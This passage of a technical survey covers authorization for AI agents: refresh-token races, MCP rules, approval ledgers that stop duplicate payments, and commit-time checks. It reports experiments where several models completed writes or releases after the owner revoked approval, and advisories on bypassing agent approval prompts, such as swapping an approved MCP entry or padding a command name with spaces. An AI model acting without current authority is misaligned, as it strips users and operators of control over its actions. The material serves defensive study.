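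- **It returns R2 again.** The agent and the thief now both hold R2. One of them uses it first, and when the other presents it after the next grace period, the issuer detects the reuse. The thief has access until then.
- **It creates a new token, R3.** The agent continues with R2 and the thief with R3. Each can keep refreshing without ever presenting the other's token, so an issuer that accepts both branches may never notice.

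Returning R2 looks like the better of the two choices. It works like an idempotency key, since repeating the request produces the original result. But the issuer has to keep R2 in a form it can send again, when it might prefer to store only a hash. Binding the refresh token to the agent's key, as DPoP allows, helps more, because a thief who has copied only R1 can't sign the proof and so can't use the grace period.

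### Several agents with one refresh token

Developers running agents in parallel have found that rotation can fail even when the network works. Suppose two copies of an agent share a stored login, and both present R1 after noticing that the access token has expired. The first copy gets R2, but the second copy's request looks like reuse of a stolen token. If the issuer then cancels the family, both copies lose access.

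OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had a version of this problem. The change note *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server* describes users seeing an error message that their refresh token had already been used, with instructions to log out and sign in again. As a partial remedy, Codex's main loop already reread the login details on disk before refreshing, and used any new tokens that another copy of Codex had saved there. The change added this step to the app server code.

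SAM's *The Rotating Token Race*, a development journal for a system that manages coding agents, describes the same collision between two Codex sessions that a user runs on one project. ClawKit, a help site for users of the OpenClaw agent, explains a `refresh_token_reused` error in the same way. When one agent refreshes the token, the other agent's copy stops working and its request to the model fails. The site recommends logging out and logging in again.

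A report about Anthropic's Claude Code, *OAuth token refresh race condition kills parent session during parallel agent spawns*, describes a lead session that sometimes lost its login when it started three or four helpers at once. The suggested workaround was to run at most three helpers and start them 30 seconds apart. The title gives a refresh race as the cause, but the symptoms alone don't prove that reuse detection caused the logout.

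These bug reports and help pages show that the problem occurs, but not how often. Ordinary web software has it too. WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026), from a company that sells login services, gives the example of a web request and a background job that need the same user's token within milliseconds of each other. WorkOS recommends a conditional write, a database update that succeeds only if the stored value hasn't changed since the program read it. This helps copies of an agent that share a database, but not copies on separate machines that each have their own saved R1, because they have no shared record to check.

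In all these cases the issuer errs towards locking the agent out, which is the safer mistake. But logging in again creates a new grant and a new family of tokens. If the agent had just made a payment and lost the reply, nothing in the new family links it to that payment, and the agent can use a valid token to ask the bank to pay again.

### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Its current rules for tokens, dated 28 July 2026, are in *Authorization* (2026) and a companion document, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). In MCP's terms, the agent's software is the client, the tool is the server, and the issuer is the authorization server.

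Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules apply to connections over the web. A tool that runs on the user's machine and exchanges text directly with the agent should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as the machine's settings.

Where the rules do apply, the client must name the server it wants to use, both when it asks for the user's permission and when it asks for a token. The server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and it may not pass the client's token on to another service. If an MCP tool needs to call a bank, it has to get a separate token from the bank's issuer, so revoking the client's token doesn't by itself revoke the one the tool uses at the bank.

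Issuers should keep access tokens short-lived, though the rules set no maximum lifetime. They must rotate refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs that can't store a secret securely, such as many apps on a user's laptop. Clients can't count on getting a refresh token. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, connects the new guidance on refresh tokens with agents that run long tasks across several systems. These agents refresh their tokens often, so they have more chances to lose a reply.

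Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), if a server refuses a request because the token's permissions are too narrow, the client should normally request a broader token. It then retries the original request, no more than a few times. Retrying is safe as long as the server refused before doing anything. If the server had already acted, the token rules provide no identifier that would let it recognize the repeated request.

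MCP's list of the standards it builds on includes neither RFC 7009 (token revocation) nor RFC 7662 (token introspection). An issuer can still offer both, and a server can use them. But a server that checks only a signed token's signature, audience, permissions and expiry time appears to meet MCP's requirements. If the user withdraws her permission, that server will keep accepting the agent's access token until it expires.

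## The view that the issuer must count approvals, not tokens

Revocation lets a user cancel an approval if she changes her mind, but it doesn't help if she still wants the agent to pay her rent and needs to make sure it pays only once. To enforce such limits, Xu and colleagues propose CapLease, a system based on counting how often each approval has led to an action.

### What the issuer counts

The issuer has to tie the count to something that stays the same when the token changes. Xu and colleagues combine the confirmation event, e_u, and its budget, b, with an *action identity*, σ, to form an *authorization instance*. The action identity describes what the user approved, such as a transfer of $500 from her account to her landlord.

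The token is not part of an instance. Rent payments for two different months have the same σ but different confirmation events, so they are separate instances with separate budgets.

The issuer must arrive at the same σ however the agent words its request. The agent might write the amount as "500" or "500.00 USD", and might identify the landlord by name or by account number. *Canonicalization* means converting requests that would have the same effect into one standard form.

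An instance with budget b has three limits:

```
permissions issued   <= b
executions admitted  <= b
effects carried out  <= b
```

The system admits an execution when it lets a program start carrying out the action. Formally, semantic replay is a breach of any of these limits, and one can be breached without the others. If the issuer creates z2 and the agent never uses it, the issuer has granted too many permissions, but no extra payment has started. If two workers start the payment with z1 at the same moment and send the bank the same idempotency key, the system has admitted two executions, but only $500 leaves the account. If the bank processes a single request twice, the user loses $1,000 even though the issuer has kept to its own limits.

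Only the last case costs the user money. The other two limits are still worth enforcing because the issuer can control them without the bank's help, and because an unused spare permission could later be used to make a duplicate payment.

### Seven routes to a second payment

Suppose the user has approved one $500 transfer and the agent has already used z1 to make it. A second transfer could follow in any of these ways:

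| What happens next | Does a list of used tokens stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent, or a thief, presents z1 again | Yes |
| The bank's reply gets lost and the agent asks for a new token | No |
| The agent replans, words the payment differently and asks for a new token | No |
| A parallel worker gets its own token for the same payment | No |
| A helper gets its own token for a payment that the parent agent has already made | No |
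| Software submits the user's old confirmation as if it were a new one | No |
| The agent crashes, restarts with no memory of the payment and asks for a new token | No |

Even a careful system can issue more than one payment token for a single approval. In *AgentCap*, the sample banking policy limits each payment token to one call and 30 seconds. Before creating a token, the policy engine checks seven conditions, including whether the recipient came from a trusted source and whether the agent's stated purpose is on a permitted list, but it doesn't check whether the user's approval has already produced a payment. An agent that times out and requests the same transfer again would appear to pass all seven checks and receive another single-use token. The designers were trying to stop malicious text from steering the agent, which is not the cause of this repeated request.

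### Issue, Prepare and Commit

CapLease takes over after other software has checked that the user approved the action. It divides the rest of the work into three steps, each of which changes a durable record called the ledger.

**Issue** creates a record of the approval with b slots, one for each permitted use. The ledger allows only one record for each pair of σ and e_u, so when the agent asks again about the same approval, the issuer finds the existing record, whatever has happened to the earlier token.

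**Prepare** claims a slot before anyone contacts the bank. The ledger checks that the slot is free and marks it as prepared in one indivisible change, so if two workers try to claim the last slot, only one succeeds. The slot also has an idempotency key, k, which stays the same when the agent replans or loses its memory because it comes from the ledger, not the agent.

**Commit** records the bank's result and marks the slot as used.

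The ledger needs the middle state, "prepared", because it can't change its own record and the bank's in one step. If it marked the slot as used only after the payment, a second worker could start a payment on the same slot in the meantime. If it marked the slot beforehand and then crashed, nobody would know whether to send the payment. A prepared slot is one whose payment may have happened, so the ledger must not give it to anyone else.

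Recovery depends on what the ledger shows after a crash:

| When the crash happens | State of the slot | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|
| Before Prepare | Free | Starts the payment normally |
| After Prepare, before the bank pays | Prepared | Sends the request with k; the bank pays |
| After the bank pays, before Commit | Prepared | Sends the request with k; the bank returns its first result |
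| After Commit | Used | Returns the recorded result |

The ledger doesn't show which of the two crashes left the slot prepared, but sending the request with k is the right response to both.

Revocation changes the same record as Prepare, so the ledger orders the two. If the user's revocation comes first, Prepare fails and nobody contacts the bank. If Prepare comes first, the payment may already be on its way, and the revocation stops only the slots still free. Without this ordering, a worker could check that the approval was still valid, pause while the user revoked it, and then send the payment anyway.

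### The $500 transfer again

Here is the rent payment under CapLease:

| Event | Slot for this approval | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|
| User approves one transfer; the issuer creates z1 | Free | $0 |
| Agent presents z1; the ledger prepares the slot with key k | Prepared | $0 |
| Bank pays; the reply gets lost | Prepared | $500 |
| Agent asks for authority again; the issuer finds the existing record and creates no new permission | Prepared | $500 |
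| Recovery sends the request again with k; the bank returns its first result | Prepared | $500 |
| The ledger commits the result | Used | $500 |

The agent can now tell the user that it has paid the rent. When she approves next month's payment, the new confirmation event gives the issuer a new record with a free slot, and the identical transfer goes through.

If the bank ignored idempotency keys, the ledger couldn't safely resend the request, so it would have to leave the slot prepared until someone found out from the bank what had happened. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a service without this protection produced duplicates.

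### Sharing a budget with a helper

Zhou and Zhang describe two purchasing agents that together buy two items with permission for only one. This is the same counting problem, but it occurs without any failure or retry. Neither agent checks anything that contains the parent's limit.

Several token designs have this gap. Prakash treats the budget in a token as a ceiling for that token, not as a balance. The verifier checks only that the declared budget isn't negative, and leaves the running total to the software that operates the agents. In *AgentCap*, a gateway checks how much of a token's budget remains, but the delegation rule requires only that a child's budget not exceed its parent's. The rule would allow a parent with a budget of one to have two children with a budget of one each. To stop the second purchase, the gateway would have to count both purchases against the parent's total.

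Zhou and Zhang propose that an agent reserve part of the shared limit before it buys anything. The limit is checked and the reservation made in one indivisible step. If the first purchasing agent reserves the only item, the second finds nothing left to reserve. The second could buy the item later if the first released its reservation without using it.

Agents can divide a larger budget between them. Suppose a user approves two purchases of an $80 concert ticket, so b = 2, and the planning agent reserves one purchase for a helper.

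| Event | Planner's slot | Helper's slot | Tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves two purchases; the planner reserves one for the helper | Free | Free | 0 |
| Planner buys a ticket | Used | Free | 1 |
| Helper sends its request, which times out | Used | Prepared | 1 |
| Planner tries to take back the helper's slot; the ledger refuses | Used | Prepared | 1 |
| Seller completes the helper's delayed request | Used | Prepared | 2 |
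| Helper repeats the request with the same key and gets the receipt | Used | Used | 2 |

The system refuses to return the helper's slot to the planner, even when the helper has no ticket, because the helper's purchase may still complete. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, work through what happens if the system refunds the slot after a timeout. The planner uses it to buy another ticket, the helper's delayed purchase then completes, and the user has three tickets on an approval for two. Every allocation looked correct when the system made it. A longer timeout doesn't remove the problem, because the planner still can't tell whether the request ran.

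Zhu and Wang, who call CapLease the closest earlier work on durable authorization, therefore keep an uncertain use charged to the budget. They account for every unit like this:

```
available + in transit + reserved + quarantined
          + committed + forfeited  =  issued
```

A unit in transit has left one agent but hasn't reached the next. A reserved unit belongs to an action that nobody has sent yet. A quarantined unit belongs to an action whose outcome is unknown, and a committed unit belongs to an action that took effect. The system can return a quarantined unit to the budget only with authenticated proof that the service never accepted the request and no longer can. Without that proof, the system can write the unit off as forfeited. The user might then get only one of the two tickets she approved, which is inconvenient but better than getting three.

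An idempotency key wouldn't solve this by itself, because it prevents one operation from happening twice but doesn't determine how many different operations an approval covers. In the three-ticket case, the planner's extra purchase has its own key, and the seller is right to treat it as a separate purchase.

Sharing one ledger also means an agent that can't reach it can't spend. Zhu and Wang show that if two groups of agents lose contact, they can't both keep the right to spend the same unallocated unit without risking overspending. A group that needs to work offline must receive its own units beforehand. If the planner does this for ten helpers and seven turn out to have nothing to buy, those seven helpers' units sit idle until they return them. Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a model checker and two database processes that they deliberately crashed, not with live agents.

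### Why the count holds

Xu and colleagues make two claims about durable memory, one of which is that an issuer can't prevent semantic replay if it remembers only which tokens are spent. Two possible histories show why. In both, the issuer's list of spent tokens contains z1, and an agent presents a genuine confirmation for a $500 transfer.

- In one history, z1 paid for something else and this approval is unused. The issuer should create a token.
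- In the other, z1 already paid for this transfer. The issuer should refuse.

The issuer has the same list and the same request in both histories, so it has to give the same answer. If it creates a token, it allows a duplicate in the second history, and if it refuses, it blocks a legitimate payment in the first. It could tell the histories apart if it had recorded which approval z1 came from, but then it would be keeping a record of approvals, as Xu and colleagues say it must. The record also has to be *monotonic*, meaning that a counted use stays counted.

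The other claim is that the ledger is enough to enforce all three limits. The uniqueness rule gives each approval one record, and the record has b slots, so the issuer never creates more than b permissions. A slot goes from free to prepared only once, so the ledger admits at most b executions. Recovery may send a request many times, but always with the key for its slot, and the service acts only once on each key, so it produces at most b effects.

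This argument depends on several assumptions, and some of them are demanding:

- **The confirmation is genuine.** Software can't forge one or present an old one as new. If malicious text can persuade the user to confirm again, she has approved a second payment and the ledger will allow it.
- **The action identity is right.** If a change in the payment's memo line produced a different σ, and the issuer still accepted the old confirmation for it, the uniqueness rule would treat the pair as new. Xu and colleagues' standard forms caught most but not all such rewordings in their tests.
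- **The tool descriptions are right.** If someone labels a tool that sends money as read-only, its requests may never reach the ledger.
- **The ledger is durable and makes each change indivisibly.** It also can't return to an earlier state, which rules out restoring it from an old backup.
- **There is no other route to the service.** An agent that also has the user's bank password can pay without the ledger.
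- **The service recognises k for as long as anyone might resend the request.** Only the limit on effects needs this assumption, because the ledger enforces the other two by itself.

The ledger therefore can't show whether a payment was a good idea, or even whether the user understood what she was approving. The issuer takes her confirmation as given and starts counting from there.

### The same protection without the new token

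Xu and colleagues also built a comparison system called the Server Ledger, which uses the same records, indivisible changes and idempotency keys as CapLease. CapLease adds an authenticated object that passes between the program that proposes an action, the one that checks authority and the one that carries it out, so that each can inspect what the user approved. The Server Ledger just keeps the record on the server. In their tests, both systems prevented every duplicate when the executing service recognised repeated keys.

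That isn't surprising, because the two systems decide whether to pay using the same information. The comparison is still useful, since without it a reader could easily credit CapLease's new kind of token with a result that came from the database behind it.

An issuer that hands out random strings or ordinary signed tokens could therefore stop semantic replay without a new format. It would need to add a table of approvals, make every payment go through it and give each use a fixed key. Without such a table, even a macaroon or a key-bound token wouldn't stop semantic replay. The format still matters for other things, such as what a thief can do with a copy and whether a helper can narrow a token by itself. CapLease's object may also be useful when different teams run parts of a system and want to check each other's work, though they would all still have to rely on the same ledger for the count.

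### The cost of remembering

An issuer that counts approvals has to store a record of each one and check it before every payment. Work on agent payments gives some idea of how much overhead this adds.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, lets a shopping agent pay with a *mandate*, a signed statement of what the user has authorized. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, found that the first version didn't require anyone to check whether an agent had already used a mandate. Their design, from eBay, places a verifier between the agent and the merchant. The verifier does four things:

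1. It checks the mandate's signature.
2. It refuses a mandate older than a set window, for which they suggest 60 seconds.
3. It hashes details such as the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted scope, and compares the result with a hash that the signature covers. This stops anyone from using the mandate at a different shop.
4. It looks up the mandate's *nonce*, a one-time identifier, in a registry. If the nonce is absent, the verifier adds it in the same indivisible step and forwards the payment. If it is present, the verifier refuses.

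In simulations, the verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. The signature accounted for roughly 2.5 milliseconds of that and the registry for 1. The verifier stopped every repeated or redirected mandate that Lan and colleagues tried, while one that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. It let redirected mandates through without the context hash and repeated ones through without the registry.

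As with any single-use token that expires, the verifier can keep the registry small by deleting a nonce once its mandate is too old to accept. But it must keep the nonce for as long as it would accept the mandate. Lan and colleagues suggest allowing about five seconds for differences between clocks. If the verifier accepts mandates for 65 seconds but deletes nonces 60 seconds after their first use, an agent could use a mandate immediately and again in the last few seconds.

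At its peak, the registry needed about 12 megabytes. Its size grows with the request rate multiplied by the window, because it has to hold every nonce from the past 60 seconds. At 10,000 requests a second, that is 600,000 nonces. Lan and colleagues conclude that the size depends on peak concurrency and not on the number of past transactions. Old transactions do drop out, but "peak concurrency" is misleading, because at 3.8 milliseconds per request only about 38 requests are in progress at any moment.

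The test didn't show the registry growing with the window because each run lasted only ten seconds and could produce at most 100,000 nonces. Extending the window beyond ten seconds therefore didn't make the registry any larger. If those nonces took up 12 megabytes, a full 60-second window would need about 72 megabytes and a five-minute window about 360. These are still small amounts for a payment system, so the objection to the registry's size looks weak even with the corrected figures.

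The registry tracks mandates, not approvals. If an agent obtains a new mandate for the same purchase, the verifier accepts that mandate because its nonce is new. The order of the steps could encourage this. The verifier records the nonce before it forwards the payment, so if the merchant's reply gets lost, it refuses the agent's legitimate retry as a replay. The agent would then naturally ask for a new mandate.

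A later version of AP2 comes closer to counting approvals. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2, released in April 2026, added replay defenses and let agents buy things while the user is away. The user signs an *open mandate*, which sets conditions, and the agent later signs a *closed mandate* for a particular purchase. The paper's security analysis requires that each closed mandate work only once, and that an open mandate support several purchases only if its terms allow that and the total stays within its limits. To enforce this, someone has to keep a running total for the open mandate, which then functions as a confirmation event with a budget.

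AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection receipt for the previous one. If the receipt gets lost, an obedient agent waits, which is safe. But the rule works only if the agent obeys it, and the specification treats agents as potential attackers. Even an honest agent that restarts from an old checkpoint might not know it had already presented a mandate. The specification also leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope, so it doesn't settle how two of them should share a limit.

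A ledger of approvals has to keep its records for longer than Lan and colleagues' registry does. A mandate may last a minute, but the issuer must keep the record of an approval until nobody can use the confirmation to obtain another token. If confirmations expire after a day, an issuer that handles 10,000 approvals a second would have about 864 million records. At 120 bytes each, the size implied by the registry's figures, they would fill about 104 gigabytes. Real records would be several times larger, since they must also contain slots, keys and results, but most issuers handle far fewer approvals. The delay is also small, at least in Xu and colleagues' tests, where the three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

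The issuer should give every confirmation an end date, because it can never safely delete a record if confirmations don't expire. It also needs the bank's retention period for idempotency keys, because the bank can discard a slot's key while the slot is still prepared.

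## The view that the executing service must decide at the last moment

CapLease's ledger decides whether a payment may go ahead before anyone contacts the bank. If the user withdraws her approval a second later, the request is already on its way and the bank has no reason to refuse it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes moving the decision to the commit point, inside the service that carries out the action. Under this rule, called *commit-time authorization*, the agent must have authority when the effect becomes durable, not only when it reads the approval.

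Programmers call this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use race. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old answer. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit from different accounts. Both checks find 9 credits spent and allow the transfer, so the team spends 11. In a larger test with 256 requests, software that checked first and transferred afterwards made about 79 transfers on average. Every design that kept the check and the transfer together made exactly 50.

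### An approval withdrawn while the files stay the same

Commit-time authorization can require five kinds of evidence. Suppose a release manager approves one version of a web shop's code for publication. An AI agent reads the approval, runs the tests and prepares the release. Meanwhile a sale starts, and the manager withdraws the approval. The agent doesn't know this and sends its request to publish.

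| Evidence | What the service has to establish | In this deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve the action did so, and the approval still stands | Fails, because the manager withdrew it |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Production still runs the version that the manager expected to replace |
| Dependencies | Any work that had to come first has finished | The tests passed |
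| Binding | The approval covers exactly this action | The request names the approved code and the production site |
| Eligibility | The worker or branch of the plan making the request may still act | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

A service that compares only the files would publish the release, since neither the new code nor the code it replaces has changed. Web services often offer this kind of comparison through `If-Match`, a request header that lets a caller make a change only if a document is still at a particular version. This stops one writer from overwriting another's work but doesn't check whether the manager still approves.

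In the opposite failure, the permission is still current but the file has changed. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes an agent session that reads a file and queues a change for approval. A second session then gets its own approval and saves a newer version. When the first session's approval comes through, the software checks who is asking, which file and operation the request names, and whether the permission is current, but not the file's version, so it overwrites the newer work. This happened in the only run that made the change, which shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

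### Two approvals that don't add up to one

Checking all five kinds of evidence can still go wrong if the evidence comes from different approvals. Suppose an agent holds evidence from two approvals and wants to issue a refund on a support ticket that has reached version 8.

| Approval | Ticket version when the approver gave it | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | No, the approver revoked it |

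Neither approval permits the refund. Approval 3 is for an older version of the ticket, and approval 4 is no longer valid. But a checker that tests each requirement separately will allow the refund, because it finds a live grant in approval 3 and evidence matching the current version in the record that came with approval 4, and both are genuine.

The checker has counted an approval that nobody gave. Version 8 might have included a new note that the customer had already received a replacement, and whoever gave approval 3 would not have seen it. Santos-Grueiro calls such mixed evidence *pooled*.

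The remedy is for issuers to sign an identifier into every piece of evidence and for the executing service to accept only a complete set in which every piece has the same identifier. Approval 3's set then fails on the version, and approval 4's fails on the grant. If approval 4 were still valid, the rule would reject the mixed set but accept approval 4's own set, so it wouldn't block a permitted refund. The rule depends on issuers being honest and never reusing an identifier. In a test built to show the problem, the software rejected a pooled set, then accepted it after Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier check. None of the evidence shows pooling in a deployed product.

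### Checking and acting in one step

CommitGate, the software that implements the rule, searches the approvals an agent offers for a set with all the evidence the policy requires. It checks the signatures and the current state, and compares the approved action with the requested one. It selects the first complete set it finds.

The result of an earlier check is provisional, because the manager could withdraw her approval before the request reaches the executing service. The service therefore repeats the check and makes the change in one indivisible step, for example inside a database transaction. A withdrawal stops the change only if it comes before this step.

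Repeating the whole selection also helps if two managers approved the same release and one has since withdrawn her approval. The service considers both approvals and can publish under the one that remains, whereas it might refuse if it rechecked only the approval CommitGate had chosen.

Santos-Grueiro tested four defenses on three small systems, with four authorized and four unauthorized cases on each. All four defenses allowed the 12 authorized changes. With no protection, all 12 unauthorized changes went through, and rereading the resource just before the write still let nine through. A service that performed the full check and the change in one step stopped all 12, and so did CommitGate when placed in front of the same service.

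The check inside the service therefore provided the safety, and a developer could build it without CommitGate. CommitGate adds an early refusal and a better explanation. In the three cases with missing evidence, it could identify what was missing.

### Carrying an approval to another service

One database transaction can't cover both an approval and a ticket if they belong to separate services. Santos-Grueiro tested five ways of handling this, with 15 runs for each combination of case and defense. All five allowed the authorized changes, but they differed when someone withdrew the approval:

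| Defense | Approval withdrawn before the final check | Approval withdrawn after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Changes the ticket | Changes the ticket |
| `If-Match` on the ticket version | Changes the ticket | Changes the ticket |
| Client rereads both services, then writes | Refuses | Changes the ticket |
| Staging step rereads both services, then writes | Refuses | Changes the ticket |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refuses | Refuses |

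A *reservation* is a short-lived, single-use permission. The approval service checks that the approval still stands, then issues a reservation containing the approval's ID, the exact action, the ticket version, an expiry time and a nonce. The ticket service checks these details, changes the ticket and records the nonce as used, all in one step.

The approver may withdraw her approval while a reservation is outstanding. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12, and the approver withdrew the approval at tick 11. The ticket service still accepted the reservation through tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. The last column of the table doesn't cover this case, because every withdrawal there came before the approval service issued a reservation.

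If a reservation expires unused, the ticket service rejects it and the ticket stays unchanged. The agent can ask for another, and the approval service checks the approval again. But very short reservations can expire too often. With 16 workers sharing one client process, the median delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost none of the 100-millisecond reservations worked. When each worker had its own process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and at least 95% of the requests succeeded, provided the workers were changing different tickets.

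When all 16 tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, no matter how long the reservations lasted. That change moved the ticket to a new version, and the other 15 reservations were for the old one.

Reservations alone don't solve the $500 problem. After a lost reply, the approval service may issue a second reservation with a new nonce, because the user's approval still stands. A version number usually prevents a duplicate change to a ticket, but a bank transfer may have no equivalent.

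Santos-Grueiro notes that commit-time authorization doesn't use up the original approval, so an application that needs single use must request an approval that can be used up. CapLease's ledger could provide one. *AID-Guard* (2026), a related design, keeps one-use authority in a database. After a lost reply, it either looks up the result or repeats the exact request under the same identifier.

### Seventeen approvals that did not cover what ran

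These failures have also occurred in released software. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. In each case, the product did something that the user's approval or the operator's policy didn't cover. The flaws have all since been fixed.

In five of them, something changed after the approval. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes a case where an OpenClaw user approves the command `sh ./script.sh` and somebody then rewrites the script. The command hasn't changed, so OpenClaw runs the new contents. The developers' first fix, on 7 March, covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. A review the next day found that it missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript, and a complete fix followed on 9 March. Even after the developers understood the problem, they had trouble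 listing every file that needed checking.

Cursor had a similar problem with MCP settings. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an attacker could put a harmless entry in a shared code repository, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious command without triggering a new approval request.

Another of the five involves a change of policy. GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026) reports that OpenClaw didn't recheck queued actions when it delivered them, so an action queued before the operator tightened the rules could still go through. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, also check a human approval just before an irreversible action, but they apply the policy that was in force when the workflow transaction began rather than the latest one. This makes it easier to reconstruct why the system allowed an action. However, a rule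 the operator tightens partway through won't stop the action, which is a poor trade if the operator tightened it because of an attack.

In the other 12 advisories, nothing changed between the approval and the action. In one of them, GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), OpenClaw removed spaces from the ends of words before showing a command to the user, but ran the original text. An attacker could add a space to a program's name so that the user approved one program and OpenClaw ran another.

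These 12 cases are stronger evidence for checking the exact action than for checking late. A last-moment check doesn't help if it compares the request with an incomplete record of what the user saw. In seven of the 17 cases, the fix was to record more of the approved action or show more of it to the user.

The advisories don't show how common such failures are. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro decided which kind of evidence each case lacked. The count excludes four more advisories that were open to dispute.

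### What agents do when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro tested whether a capable agent would notice by itself that it no longer had permission, using five models on 18 synthetic tasks. The instructions told each agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. When the agent's first preparation or write returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another fact the action depended on.

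Each model faced 36 such changes under three conditions. In the first, it received no signal. In the second, it received a factual notice with the result of its preparation. In the third, it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authority on unprotected services.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
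| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused some of its requests as possible cyber misuse, a category that also covers harmless security work. The refusals depended partly on the task, so the remaining runs aren't a random sample.

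The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 cases, they had no tool that could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task acted without authority. The other 14 cases are a fairer test of vigilance, because the agent could have discovered the change with an ordinary read. Qwen still made an unauthorized change in 11 of them, Gemma in 13, GPT in 8 and Sonnet in 9. Fable made one in 6 of the 11 cases its provider answered.

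The notice helped every model. Twelve of Qwen's 15 remaining failures occurred because it sent the preparation and the final change together, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12.

An agent that follows a warning may still be unable to judge when it has permission. In a narrower experiment, each model received the result of a validity check and chose whether to commit or abort. GPT committed only 4 of the 215 actions flagged as invalid, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones. Qwen committed 207 of the flagged actions and all the harmless ones.

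Ordinary measures of success can hide the problem too. Santos-Grueiro took three retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and revoked the account owner's permission just before the first change. Every model except Qwen completed all three tasks anyway, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

### Code releases and pending approvals

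The OpenHands test is closer to the web-shop example. OpenHands, a software development agent, had to fix two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and publish the result. Santos-Grueiro ran each task twice per model in each condition. When the owner silently revoked the production approval and the release service checked only the code, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. With the full check, the service allowed all 12 releases that had approval and none whose approval had been revoked.

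The service was certain to accept the 12 revoked releases because it never checked the approval. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. They published to a separately approved staging site in 11 of 12 runs, as the release instructions directed, and stopped in the other. None had checked the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they hit errors or ran out of steps, so their results provide little evidence of how they handle revocation.

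LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause an agent while a person reviews a pending action. The version tested didn't recheck the approval policy or outside state before running the action. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during the pause, and LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorized writes. With CommitGate and a protected ticket service, the system refused all 28. Better judgement in the model would not have helped, because the model wasn't called between the change and the write.

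In a broader test, the five models attempted 131 writes on ticket tasks. The protected system allowed the 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. It refused sixteen of those because a field the agent hadn't read had changed, and the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket. These refusals were correct under that policy, but a user might well have found them annoying.

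In one case, the ticket changed without any interference from the experimenter. Each model proposed two writes together, both approved at version 7 of the ticket. The first write advanced the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had approval for the current version. LangChain made the second write for all five models, while the protected system refused it every time. If the reviewer had read both proposals and wanted both, LangChain did what she intended and the stricter policy blocked a write she wanted.

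*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found a similar contrast when agents were recovering from failures. In payment tests, relying on an earlier approval stopped none of the 112 operations whose authority was out of date. Checking again at each sensitive step stopped all 112, and recovery still worked in all 16 cases where the authority remained valid. The tests ran locally and followed a script, and no agent planned the payments.

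### The added delay

Santos-Grueiro reports that CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, and less than 1 millisecond to the whole process, compared with a simpler program that already enforced the same policy and used the same reservations. The figures therefore don't measure how much time CommitGate would add to a service that has no protection.

The whole process, from the first check through the reservation to the change, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. That is still short compared with the time a language model usually takes, but the delay could matter more to a service that has to make many changes quickly.

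### What the last check can miss

Santos-Grueiro supports the design with machine-checked proofs that the service never makes a protected change without a complete, valid set of evidence. The proofs assume three conditions that are difficult to meet in practice: every change goes through the service, the check and the change form one indivisible step, and the policy names every fact that matters.

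*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) presents another last-moment checker, BSC-R. It blocked every invalid action in tests of the facts it was designed to track. But it let through 25% of a broader set of 2,560 attacks, because some of them depended on facts it didn't track, such as where a piece of data had come from. A reconstruction of the CommitGate approach, which Shu labels "CommitGuard-faithful", let through 44.5%.

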